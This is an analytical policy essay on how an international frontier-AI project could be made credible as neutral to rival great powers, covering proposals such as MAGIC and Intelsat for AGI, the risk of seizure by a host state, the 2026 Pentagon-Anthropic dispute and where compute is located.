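# Making an International AI Project Credible as Neutral to Rival Great Powers

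## What an international AI project is and what a rival means by neutral

An international AI project is an organisation that several governments oversee and that builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Writers on the subject also call it a joint project or a consortium. Most of them have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do. No such organisation existed in mid-2025, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom surveyed the options in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Companies built the leading models at that time.

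Any joint project would therefore start out unequal. One member, the leading state, would bring most of the technology and expect most of the influence. The rival is a competing great power that has to decide whether to join the project, tolerate it or race against it. In most proposals, the leading state is the United States and the rival is China. The rival's decision depends largely on whether it believes the project is neutral, and a founding treaty cannot make the project neutral just by declaring it so.

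### Weights, training, inference and compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, calls the weights "just a list of numbers" in the proposal *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. Anyone with the list and enough computers can run the model. Copying the list leaves the original where it was, so the owner may never notice a theft.

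Training sets the weights. The developer repeatedly runs the network on enormous quantities of data, measures its errors and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce them. Regulators measure a training run by counting its arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations), because that count is a rough guide to how capable the resulting model will be.

Inference means running a trained model, whether to answer a user or to have an AI agent work on a task. The chips available for inference determine how many copies of the model can work at once. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, imagine a country that has the world's best model but 10,000 times less inference capacity than its rival, and so has, in effect, 10,000 times fewer copies. Two states with identical weights can therefore differ greatly in how much work their AI can do.

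Compute is the chips and data centres that training and inference require. Unlike weights, it occupies a site, draws a great deal of power and falls under some state's law. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) chose to control compute because outsiders can detect it far more easily than algorithms or data. They cite an estimate from the time that fewer than 100 actors in the world, probably about 30, could gather enough compute to train a leading model. They acknowledge that better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so any legal limit on compute has to fall over time to keep covering the same capabilities.

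### Why states care who gets there first

Bostrom lists several military uses for AI: planning and logistics, the control of drones and robots, rapid weapons research, and cyber and information operations. A general-purpose model could help with all of these without anyone having designed it for war. AGI could also affect military power through the economy. If it made one country's economy grow very fast, the gap in wealth would probably turn into a gap in military power, even if that country had no hostile plans.

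Goldstein and Salib argue that a state that falls behind in the middle of a race therefore has a strong incentive to attack before the leader's advantage becomes permanent. They also explain why the two powers cannot disarm as the United States and Russia partly did with nuclear missiles. Building fewer missiles frees money for schools, but giving up frontier AI also means giving up the medicine, science and income that the same models would produce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) nonetheless sets out a treaty to postpone AI that far exceeds human abilities, potentially for decades. Still, Goldstein and Salib's argument explains why so many proposals would have states build the technology together.

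The possible speed of AI progress makes all of this more acute. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, a loop in which AI speeds up the making of better AI, and urged governments to act. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A competitor in an ordinary industry can live with a gap that size, but if the loop is strong, the gap could grow faster than the laggard can close it. Neither government can be sure in advance whether the loop will be that strong.

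### The proposals

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is the most sweeping proposal. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a single, highly secure facility should be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with training runs above a threshold (they suggested 10^24 FLOP) banned everywhere else. The United States and China could champion it together, on neutral ground such as Singapore. *Taking control* (2023) repeats the plan as part of a wider set of policies against extinction risk.

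"CERN for AI" is a label that covers several different things. The original CERN is the particle-physics laboratory that twelve European states founded by treaty in 1954. According to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay critical of the idea, the Simon Institute, a governance think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the name. The main senses are these:

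- A safety laboratory. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite CERN as a precedent for a joint project on the technical risks of AI, which they keep apart from any body that would build or distribute frontier models.
- A European public research centre. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, want one with CERN's treaty, public funding and physical site, and object that the Commission has borrowed the name for supercomputers and research grants. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* puts more weight on competitiveness, and on computing power with which Europe could train frontier models of its own.
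- A pooled frontier project. Brundage would have a growing coalition of countries and companies merge their civilian efforts, securing the chips and data centres first and scaling up the models last, until the collaboration leads the field.
- An institution for scientists who use AI, the subject of Koukoulopoulos (2026), in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*

Of these, Brundage's version raises the question of neutrality most directly, since it would aim to overtake everyone else. He leaves open which countries would belong.

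"Intelsat for AGI" takes its name from the organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to build a global satellite network. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed the model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), and MacAskill added a draft treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and countries essential to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's approval for any training run of their own above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit suggested for MAGIC three years earlier.

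In April 2025, Goldstein and Salib proposed a joint AI laboratory sponsored only by the United States and China. The two governments would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, fund the result until it was the best laboratory in the world, and divide the inference compute roughly equally. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version.

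Under Bostrom's open global investment model, also from 2025, one or more companies, rather than an intergovernmental body, would develop AGI. The host government, meaning the state where the company is legally based, would regulate the work, and investors everywhere, including strategic rivals, could buy shares. This is not a joint project in the strict sense, but it is a useful comparison because it addresses the same worry by a different method.

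These designs treat the rival very differently. The joint laboratory cannot exist without the rival, and MAGIC was proposed in the hope that the rival would be among its champions. Allies would found and lead Intelsat for AGI. MacAskill's draft invites China to join later, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier, but he presumes that Washington would refuse China as a founder. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further, proposing a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies and counting a clear lead over adversaries among the partnership's merits. Bostrom's model falls between these extremes because the rival may buy in, but the host government writes the rules.

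### Three fears

Here, a project is neutral if no single state or bloc can use it to gain a decisive advantage over another. A rival will judge the project by what its members can do, with little regard for what they intend. The rival has three things to fear.

One risk, which the designers themselves take seriously, is that a single state takes the project over. MacAskill's note describes a case in which the United States seizes full control of the data centres once AGI exists. To prevent this, his draft splits the weights among the founders and gives all of them shutdown switches. Bostrom expects an AGI company to be a more tempting target for nationalisation than an arms manufacturer, because it would earn more and employ fewer people.

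Another is that the project stays international but turns against the rival by proper procedure. Other members might outvote it on every decision that matters, or expel it. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the members can vote to exclude a state that is willing to pay and to follow the rules. They can also vote on whether a non-member is "in good standing", and a country that loses that status also loses all AI-related trade. With enough votes, the leading state and its friends could do this to China without breaking the treaty.

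The third fear is that the rival keeps its seat and vote but does not get the project's results. Hausenloy and colleagues expect broad participation in the ban on outside development but narrow participation in the most advanced research, and they think states would join even without access to that research. That may be a fair bargain for a small country, but a great power that had closed its own laboratories in exchange would find it much harder to accept. Bostrom acknowledges the same problem in his own model. A host government might restrict sales of the strongest systems on security grounds, and he thinks rivals might therefore build their own, even if they held large stakes and trusted the United States to respect their property.

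That last admission shows how a design can address one fear but not another. Shares protect the rival's claim to the profits, but they do not give it use of the model in a crisis, when the rival would most want it.

### Neutral, impartial, inclusive, legitimate

Advocates of joint projects often use "neutral" interchangeably with "inclusive," "impartial" and "legitimate," but a project can have any of those other three qualities without being neutral. A project is inclusive if many states may join, impartial if its officials apply the same rules to every member, and legitimate if those it affects accept its right to decide.

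Intelsat is the clearest case of inclusion without neutrality. Its founding agreements committed members to a single global system open to all states, and many developing countries joined. Yet the United States ran the organisation. Under the interim arrangements of 1964, its share of the votes could never fall below half, and Comsat, a private company that Congress had created, managed the whole system. According to Forethought's history, a large part of the American motive was to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which set up a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971.

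A project can also be legitimate without being neutral. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* holds that an allied project would face fewer doubts about its legitimacy if several democratically accountable governments formed it. MacAskill expects democracies in a coalition to insist on checks and balances, since each would fear domination by the others. Both points may well be right, but they offer little to a state outside the coalition. Checks among allies might stop the United States from dominating Canada while doing nothing to stop the two from jointly dominating China. MacAskill lists a potentially larger lead over competitors among the advantages of an international project over a purely American one.

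Impartiality is the easiest of the three to confuse with neutrality, but it is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. Even a scrupulously fair secretariat does not make a project neutral if the host state's police can enter the building. Goldstein and Salib's laboratory would produce one model suited to American politics and values and another suited to Chinese ones, so neither would be impartial. The laboratory could still be neutral between its two sponsors if each really received an equal model and equal compute. India or the European Union would have good reason to dispute its neutrality, because it would exclude every other country from control.

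### The commitment problem

Even if the leading state sincerely offers a design that addresses all three fears on paper, the rival still has a reason to hesitate, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Leaders and circumstances change, so a promise that serves a state's interest when it is made may not serve it later. No court above the great powers can hold them to the original terms. A rational state keeps its word as long as the penalty others can impose is larger than the gain from breaking it.

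In most treaties those two quantities change slowly, but frontier AI could raise the gain and lower the penalty at the same time. As the project's models approach decisive advantage, a state gains more by taking them for itself, and it has less to fear from retaliation once it holds that advantage. Finke's analysis of AI treaties in general supports this. He concludes that where signatories cannot physically halt one another's development, a great power keeps its promise mainly to protect its reputation, and that reputation is worth most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it. He considers that gain uncertain. If he is right, the deterrent may fail when the incentive to take the models is strongest.

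The United States kept its promise to give up control of Intelsat, but it had less to lose than it might with AI. In 1964 it obtained control quickly by promising to renegotiate later, on terms that everyone expected to be worse for it. The definitive agreements took effect in 1973, the United States lost its majority, and Comsat gave up the management after a transition. But all the parties had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the control that Washington surrendered was already losing value. The satellite communications market is also much smaller than the AI market. Forethought puts them today at about $23 billion and over $600 billion. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that if American dominance in AI grows with time, the United States may be less willing to strike such a bargain.

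The draft treaty of 2026 nonetheless copies the arrangement. Its terms are interim, and permanent ones must follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. A suspicious reader in Beijing would notice that if AGI arrives before 2045, the leading state may not have to renegotiate until several years after AGI has given it its strongest reason not to concede anything.

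A promise can still be credible if breaking it would be visible, damaging to whoever made it, or impossible, and much of the design work in these proposals aims to meet one of those conditions. Goldstein and Salib propose their laboratory as the remedy for the case in which one side secretly keeps a better model than the one it shares. Bostrom relies on wealthy and influential shareholders inside the leading state, who would lose money if their government seized the company. The effectiveness of each such device has to be judged separately.

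### A test for each part of the design

A rival can mostly judge whether the project is neutral by asking what the leading state could do alone, how soon the other states would know, and what they could still do about it.

Kinds of betrayal differ in whether one state could act alone, whether the others would find out, and what they could do about it. The leading state could pass a law nationalising the project without anyone else's consent, but the others would know the same day. Bostrom lists some weak but real remedies, among them diplomatic pressure and, as a last resort, seizing any data centres on their own soil. An intelligence service that copied the weights might manage it alone, and the other members might never find out. If they did, there would be nothing to recover, since the original would still be in place. A secret data centre, by contrast, takes time to build, and the construction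 is hard to hide.

How early a rival can detect cheating matters as much as whether it can detect it at all. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned at gigawatt scale would take twelve. From such figures he derives a four-month notice period for withdrawal from an AI treaty, so that the signatories can stay ahead of an outside state that has acquired the chips and is starting to build. A rival that has closed its own programme and then discovers that the leading state has cheated would likewise need months to build computing capacity, and more months to catch up in models. If the warning comes too late for that, the rival has no remedy, which is why the third question usually decides the matter.

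The observer in this test is hostile but rational. It assumes the worst about the leading state's intentions but responds to evidence. Bostrom insists that the joint project should be compared with arrangements that could actually come about. For China, the most likely of these are an American government programme or a handful of American companies, and in either case it would have no vote and no power to shut the work down. To be worth joining, a joint project must leave the rival less exposed than it would be if it stayed out and raced, but it does not need perfect answers to all three questions.

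## Seizure by the host state

A joint project's offices, data centres and legal seat must be located in some state's territory, and that state is a host. Seizure means that a host takes control of the project's facilities, models or people, by law or by force. A host could send soldiers into a data centre, or it could send a secret order to one engineer. The secret order is perhaps the greater worry for a rival, which might never find out about it.

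### The routes, from mild to total

A host state could act most quietly by compelling the project's staff to help it. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, a closed American court can order a landlord, custodian or other named person to help the government with surveillance and to keep that help secret. The Act covers surveillance of foreign powers and their agents, which would include a rival's delegates to a joint project. The American government could use it more readily to obtain the delegates' messages than the model's weights. China might well host part of a laboratory that it half owned, and Article 7 of its National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader than the American statute. It requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn of it.

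A host state can also give its own work priority over that of other members. Bostrom notes that the Defense Production Act lets a US president, by executive order, force companies to disclose what their technology can do and to fill "rated orders" from the government ahead of other customers, in extreme cases at controlled prices. Applied to a joint project's data centres on American soil, such an order could give American work priority on the chips. Ownership, votes and weights would not change, but the other members would get less computing time. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian equipment and facilities once it has ordered a mobilisation.

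The United States can also act against the foreign partner instead of the project. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can block a foreign stake or attach conditions to it, which Bostrom says can include a cap on the stake's size and limits on the investor's votes and access to information. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared an emergency can freeze a foreign government's property, and can confiscate it if that government has taken part in hostilities against the United States. A rival could therefore lose its share in a joint project while the project continued.

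The host state could also let the project work undisturbed but block the export of its products. The United States could do this under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. China requires a licence to export technologies listed in a government catalogue, and it added recommendation algorithms to that list in 2020, while Washington was pressing for a sale of TikTok.

Outright nationalisation requires more legal authority, at least in peacetime. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Congress can grant that authority, and the Fifth Amendment then entitles the owner to just compensation. China's constitution and its Foreign Investment Law of 2019 likewise permit expropriation in the public interest, with compensation. Monetary compensation is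 of little use to a state that joined the project for the model.

Force is the host state's last resort. In April 1944, soldiers carried the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward out of his Chicago office in his chair after he defied the government's wartime labour orders. The courts had not yet resolved the dispute over a second, wider takeover when the army returned the business in 1945.

In general, the more control a route gives the host, the easier it is to notice. A rated order, for example, might be mistaken for a maintenance problem for some weeks. A host that wants an advantage without a penalty therefore has good reason to keep to the milder routes for as long as they give it enough of an advantage.

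### When seizure pays

A small calculation shows when a host would be tempted to go all the way. Let V be the value of the project to whoever controls it, in arbitrary units. Let p be the chance that a seizure works, and c the penalty that the host pays for trying, such as sanctions, lost trade or military retaliation. If the host keeps the bargain, it receives a share s of the value. If a failed attempt leaves it with nothing, the host seizes when

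p·V − c > s·V.

MacAskill's proposal for Forethought gives the United States 52% of the equity, so the host's share is s = 0.52. Assume that a seizure succeeds with probability p = 0.6 and brings a penalty of c = 20. When the project is worth 100, seizing yields 60 − 20 = 40 on average and staying yields 52, so the host stays. When the project is worth 300, seizing yields 180 − 20 = 160 on average and staying yields 156, so the host seizes. The host's decision changes because better AI has made the project more valuable, even though the promise, the treaty and the penalty are the same.

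Rearranging the inequality shows that, if p is larger than s, the host seizes the project once V exceeds c / (p − s). Small changes in the assumptions can change this threshold a lot.

| Assumptions | Host seizes once V exceeds |
|---|---|
| Share 52%, p = 0.6, c = 20 | 250 |
| Penalty doubled to 40 | 500 |
| Chance of success cut to 0.55 | 667 |
| Chance of success cut to 0.5 | No value is high enough |
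| Share cut to 33% | 74 |

Doubling the penalty doubles the value at which the host defects, but this may delay seizure only briefly if AI is improving fast. Cutting the chance that seizure succeeds from 0.6 to 0.55 raises that value by more, and once the chance falls below the host's own share, the host does not gain from seizure at any value. A penalty could also deter seizure at any value if it grew with the project. With these numbers, it would have to be at least 8% of V. The host might lose that much if key staff resigned and foreign suppliers stopped delivering chips.

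The last row shows a trade-off for anyone who wants a neutral project. A rival would object to a large American share, but that share also gives Washington a reason not to seize the project. Designers who cut the share to reassure China also need to make an American seizure less likely to succeed.

Most of what the calculation leaves out would make seizure more attractive. Sole control of a decisive technology is probably worth more than the sum of the shares. If it is worth one and a half times as much, the tipping point falls from 250 to about 53, and the host in the first example seizes immediately. The host would also still have its own companies and engineers after a failed attempt. If it kept a fifth of the value after failing, that alone would lower the tipping point from 250 to 125.

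A host that expects V to keep rising may prefer to delay seizure, and members who foresee this may pull out or retaliate before the seizure happens. A host could also take a larger share without seizing the whole project. If it used priority orders to raise its effective share from 52% to 60%, it would gain 8% of V at almost no risk.

The numbers also reflect what the host's leaders believe, which may be wrong. A safeguard that would defeat a seizure will not deter one if the president's advisers think they can get around it. A safeguard is credible to a rival only if the host believes that seizure would fail and the rival can see that the host believes this.

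### What a headquarters agreement protects

International organisations usually rely on a headquarters agreement, a treaty in which the host promises to keep its police and courts away from them. CERN signed one with Switzerland in 1955 and, after its site spread across the border, another with France in 1972. Broadly, host officials may not enter the premises without the Director-General's consent, the archives are inviolable, local courts have no jurisdiction over the organisation, and its property is exempt from requisition and expropriation. Disputes go to arbitration.

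These promises bind the host government in its dealings with the organisation. They stop an ambitious prosecutor, a tax inspector or a creditor with a court order. They also make a serious intrusion unmistakable, because police entry without consent breaches a treaty whatever the pretext. A rival would want such an agreement for that reason alone.

Legal protections would not stop a determined host. Swiss headquarters agreements customarily reserve the government's right to take precautions for the country's security, and a host seeking control of an AGI project would surely cite security. In the United States, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty in domestic courts, so Congress could make a seizure legal under US law even if it still breached international law. Arbitration would follow, but the host's control of the AI might well make the ruling irrelevant before it was issued.

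In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who was due to address the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Most member states considered the refusal a violation of the UN's headquarters agreement with the United States, but they could not compel it to issue the visa, so the Assembly met in Geneva to hear him. An international AI project could not move in this way if its main assets were data centres in the host state.

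MacAskill's preferred design would also contract out the development of AGI to one or more companies, and he names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. This leaves a gap, because the international organisation's immunity would not normally extend to its contractors. The people who trained the model would work for American firms, subject to the Defense Production Act and everything else described above, while the treaty protected the secretariat.

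### Bostrom's defences against expropriation

The developer in Bostrom's open global investment model cannot use immunity, because it is an ordinary company under the host's law. Bostrom accepts that investors could reasonably fear expropriation in practice, given the American government's tools, and he devotes an appendix to ways of making it harder. A joint project could adopt most of these protections.

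The easiest safeguard to adopt is a pledge by American leaders, made at the outset and repeated from time to time, not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom would like to see this in laws and treaties but thinks informal statements are better than nothing. In the calculation above, a pledge adds the embarrassment of a broken promise to c. This penalty is fixed and probably small, and a president who did not make the promise may not feel it at all.

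The company could also lobby against seizure. Defence contractors hire former officials and spread their factories across important political districts, and few politicians want to nationalise them. Bostrom himself doubts that lobbying would work as well for an AGI company, which might be blamed for putting many people out of work.

Legal structures may secure compensation for a seizure without preventing it. Bostrom suggests placing some of the intellectual property in overseas holding companies, as oil and mining firms do in unstable countries. ConocoPhillips held its Venezuelan projects through Dutch companies, which gave it the protection of an investment treaty, but Venezuela took the projects anyway in 2007. An international tribunal awarded ConocoPhillips about $8.7 billion in 2019, and the company has had great difficulty collecting it. Money could compensate an oil company, but no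 tribunal could restore what a state would lose if it had given up its own AI programme in return for a stake in the joint one.

Bostrom also suggests physical measures, such as putting data centres abroad and giving foreign governments remote switches. These are more promising because they discourage attempts at seizure. He argues that Washington is less likely to try if it knows that confiscation would miss important assets overseas.

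His most original defence is the self-interest of influential American shareholders, which he compares to multinationals taking on prominent local families as co-investors. Unlike the other penalties, this deterrent does not fade as the AI improves, because the shareholders' potential losses grow with the value of the company.

Elite shareholders may protect the company without protecting the rival's stake in it, because the host can choose whom to expropriate. It could freeze the Chinese stake and leave every American shareholder untouched, or better off. It could also nationalise the company and pay its domestic owners generously.

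Another part of Bostrom's model could make seizure easier. Because AI may move faster than regulation, he thinks effective oversight could require the company and government to work unusually closely together, with officials inside the firm or on a board that monitors it continuously. That may well be sensible for safety, but it also means that if the host state seized the project, it would already have people inside who knew how everything worked. Bostrom says that deep government involvement would call for extra safeguards for shareholders, but the ones he offers are those just described.

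### The Pentagon and Anthropic

No state has yet seized a frontier AI developer. The closest case is the 2026 dispute between the American Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The facts below come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

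American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company's leaders until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if they refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or the department might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

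Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. He gave departments that depended on them six months to phase them out, and threatened to use the full power of the presidency "to make them comply" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, though the company would keep serving his department for up to six months. Agencies began cutting off access the same day.

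The formal designation followed in early March. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal bases for it, a procurement statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged each in a different court and got opposite results.

The California court ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and exceeded its authority under § 3252, which covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage a national security system. The department had suggested that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that once the department had deployed a model, the company could not access it, change it, shut it down or see how the department used it. The court also found it significant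 that Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security a few days before he declared it a threat.

The federal appeals court in Washington instead ruled for the government on 25 September, by two votes to one. It found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 act or the Constitution, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that the department "had ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued integration into its information systems posed a national security risk covered by the act. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for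 refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A rival's analyst should be careful about what to conclude from this case. The US government stopped buying from Anthropic and tried to make others stop too, which is closer to a boycott than to a seizure. It did not take the weights, the data centres or the company, and it never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. On 4 March, after the designation had been signed, a senior official was still emailing Anthropic about contract terms and wrote that "we are very close here". One federal court struck the measures down in strong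 language. The case offers some support for the view that American law restrains the American government.

The deadline came three days after the ultimatum, however, and the courts needed months. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active armed conflict. A government would be most likely to seize an AGI project in a similar crisis, when judges would have the same reason not to intervene.

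The reason for the dispute may matter more than its outcome. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power over" it, and he later accused the company of seeking such a veto. Anthropic's restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce. A joint project would give foreign governments vetoes that they could enforce with keys and switches. An administration that signed the treaty would have accepted those vetoes, and a treaty carries more weight than a vendor's terms of service, but a later president might object to them as Hegseth did.

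Foreign partners would also have weaker legal protection than Anthropic had. The California court observed that § 3252 omits the usual procedures for excluding a contractor, presumably because most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no due process rights. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer complained at the appeal hearing in May that the government normally reserves the label for companies from countries it regards as adversaries. A project with Chinese staff, Chinese shareholders and a Chinese veto would fit the purpose of these laws much better than an American company with a security clearance does.

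The case also bears on Bostrom's hope for influential defenders. Within about a week of the first filing, the appeals court had received briefs supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired officers, technology trade associations, employees of OpenAI and Google, and 149 former judges. Despite this impressive support, the designation remained in place. Anthropic was privately held at the time, so the case does not show what millions of shareholders would have done.

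### Which host?

A great power is the most dangerous host. It has its own engineers and data centres to run a captured model, and an army that discourages retaliation, so p is high and c is low. It is also the most likely host, because it has the power supply, the companies and the bargaining strength. MacAskill would put half of the project's data centres in the United States, partly because the US government would otherwise be less willing to join.

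An ally of the leading state would find it harder to exploit what it took. With a 2% share, a 5% chance of making a seizure work and the same penalty of 20, a small host would gain from seizure only if V exceeded about 667. But the rival would worry that the ally might act on the leading state's behalf. In a recent example, the Dutch government used a 1952 law in September 2025 to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. Court documents later showed that American officials had pressed the Dutch government about the firm's Chinese chief executive. China responded to the takeover by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, where much of the finishing work takes place. European carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November.

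The Nexperia case shows that an allied host will take control of a company from its Chinese owner in peacetime, using a statute that few people remembered. The Dutch government backed down because China physically held a part of the production process that the Dutch could not replace, and China could use this as leverage within days.

Switzerland, the usual example of a neutral host, has weaker standing with the great powers than its reputation suggests. Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Swiss government adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia. Russia put Switzerland on its list of unfriendly countries in March. In August it rejected a Swiss offer to represent Ukrainian interests in Russia, saying that Switzerland was no longer neutral.

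Switzerland replied, in effect, that neutrality forbids military support for a belligerent but permits economic sanctions. Consistent with that view, it refused to let Germany pass on Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine. The distinction would be hard to apply to frontier AI, which is both a commercial product and a military asset. Beijing could not know in advance whether its access to the model would count as trade or as military aid if Switzerland hosted the project during a war over Taiwan and the European Union imposed sanctions on China. China still accepts Switzerland as a place to negotiate, and met the United States in Geneva for trade talks in May 2025, but meeting there for a weekend is a much smaller commitment than keeping its AI there.

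The Crypto AG affair is worse for the Swiss because it involved secret control rather than open policy. The company, based near Zug, sold encryption machines to more than a hundred governments, many of which valued its Swiss address. In February 2020, the *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the firm in 1970 and rigged its machines so they could read customers' messages. The CIA remained the owner until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in November 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company, and had later benefited from it.

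This was a mild form of seizure, in which foreign services controlled a trusted supplier for decades while its ownership on paper, its staff and its flag all looked Swiss. The Soviet Union and China suspected the firm's links with the West and never bought from it, so the countries misled by Swiss neutrality were mostly those less able to check. A great power deciding whether to trust an AI project in Switzerland would remember this and want to inspect the machines itself.

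A neutral host may still be useful as the project's legal seat. It keeps the project's files, meetings and staff disputes out of reach of the leading state's courts, and makes it harder for that state to use visas as leverage. But it offers very little protection if the data centres and developers are in Texas.

The remaining option is to split the project among several host states, so that none holds all of it. CERN, whose site straddles the Franco-Swiss border, is a modest precedent, though it crossed the border to make room for accelerators. A leading state with a 52% share would lose its incentive to seize the project if splitting the assets cut its chance of a successful seizure below 52%. Leaving that state with half of the data centres, as MacAskill proposes, would achieve this only if half were too few to run the model with decisive effect. The United States could also move a captured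 model onto the many data centres that its companies own outside the project.

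## Where the computing power stands and whose law reaches it

A joint project can quickly copy its weights to another continent, but its chips stay where they are installed. If the project breaks up, each member keeps roughly the computing power on its own soil, whatever share the treaty gave it. A rival therefore has good reason to study where the chips will be located as closely as it studies the voting rules.

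### What each state holds after a break-up

Suppose the project owns 100 units of compute. In an allied layout, the leading state hosts 50 and eight allies host 6.25 each. If every host seizes what it has, the leading state ends up with eight times as much as each ally, and a rival that hosts no compute gets none. The allies could match the leading state by pooling their machines, but if three of them stayed out, the other five would have only 31.25 units.

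In a balanced layout, the leading state and the rival each host 40 units, and third states host the other 20. If both powers seize the units they host, they end up level. If one of them also won over all the third states, it would lead by 60 to 40, which is a real advantage but a much smaller one.

These figures leave out the chips that companies own outside the project, which could also run a captured model. For illustration, the table uses assumed holdings of 100 units for the leading state's companies and 25 for the rival's.

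| Layout | Leading state | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied, project chips only | 50 | 0 | – |
| Balanced, project chips only | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Allied, with private chips | 150 | 25 | 6 |
| Balanced, with private chips | 140 | 65 | 2.2 |

Balancing the project's own sites helps the rival a great deal, but to make the rival safe, the project would also have to absorb most private compute or grow much larger than it. With 1,000 units in the project and the same private chips, the balanced layout would leave the two powers at 500 and 425 units. A rival can check some of this without anyone's permission, because the research group Epoch AI runs a public database, *AI data centers*, that covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

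MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought follows the allied layout, with half the compute in the United States. He argues that this would make the United States more willing to join, and that electricity there is generally cheaper than in other likely founding countries and its supply easier to expand than in many of them. The other half would be "on the territory of a Founding Member country or countries" and need not be split evenly, so Canada could host all of it. China would host none, because it could join only as a non-founding member.

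Goldstein and Salib want a balance between the two rivals. They point out that a leader can share its model while giving up almost nothing, which lets the laggard catch up at once. But a chip doing American work can't do Chinese work at the same time. A shared model is worth little to a side that can run far fewer copies of it, so they call for a roughly equal split of inference compute, which they describe as perhaps the most ambitious part of their plan.

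They do not specify where the chips should be located, or whether private chips count towards each side's half. A right to half the running time of a data centre in Texas would fit their wording, but China would lose access as soon as someone in Texas disconnected the cable. China would want its half at home, or at least somewhere outside United States control. Inference, at least, is easy to divide between sites, because each copy of a model can run within a single site.

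### The plan of 1946

American officials faced a similar problem after the Second World War, when only the United States had atomic weapons and the large plants that made material for them. A board chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, proposed a solution in the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself.

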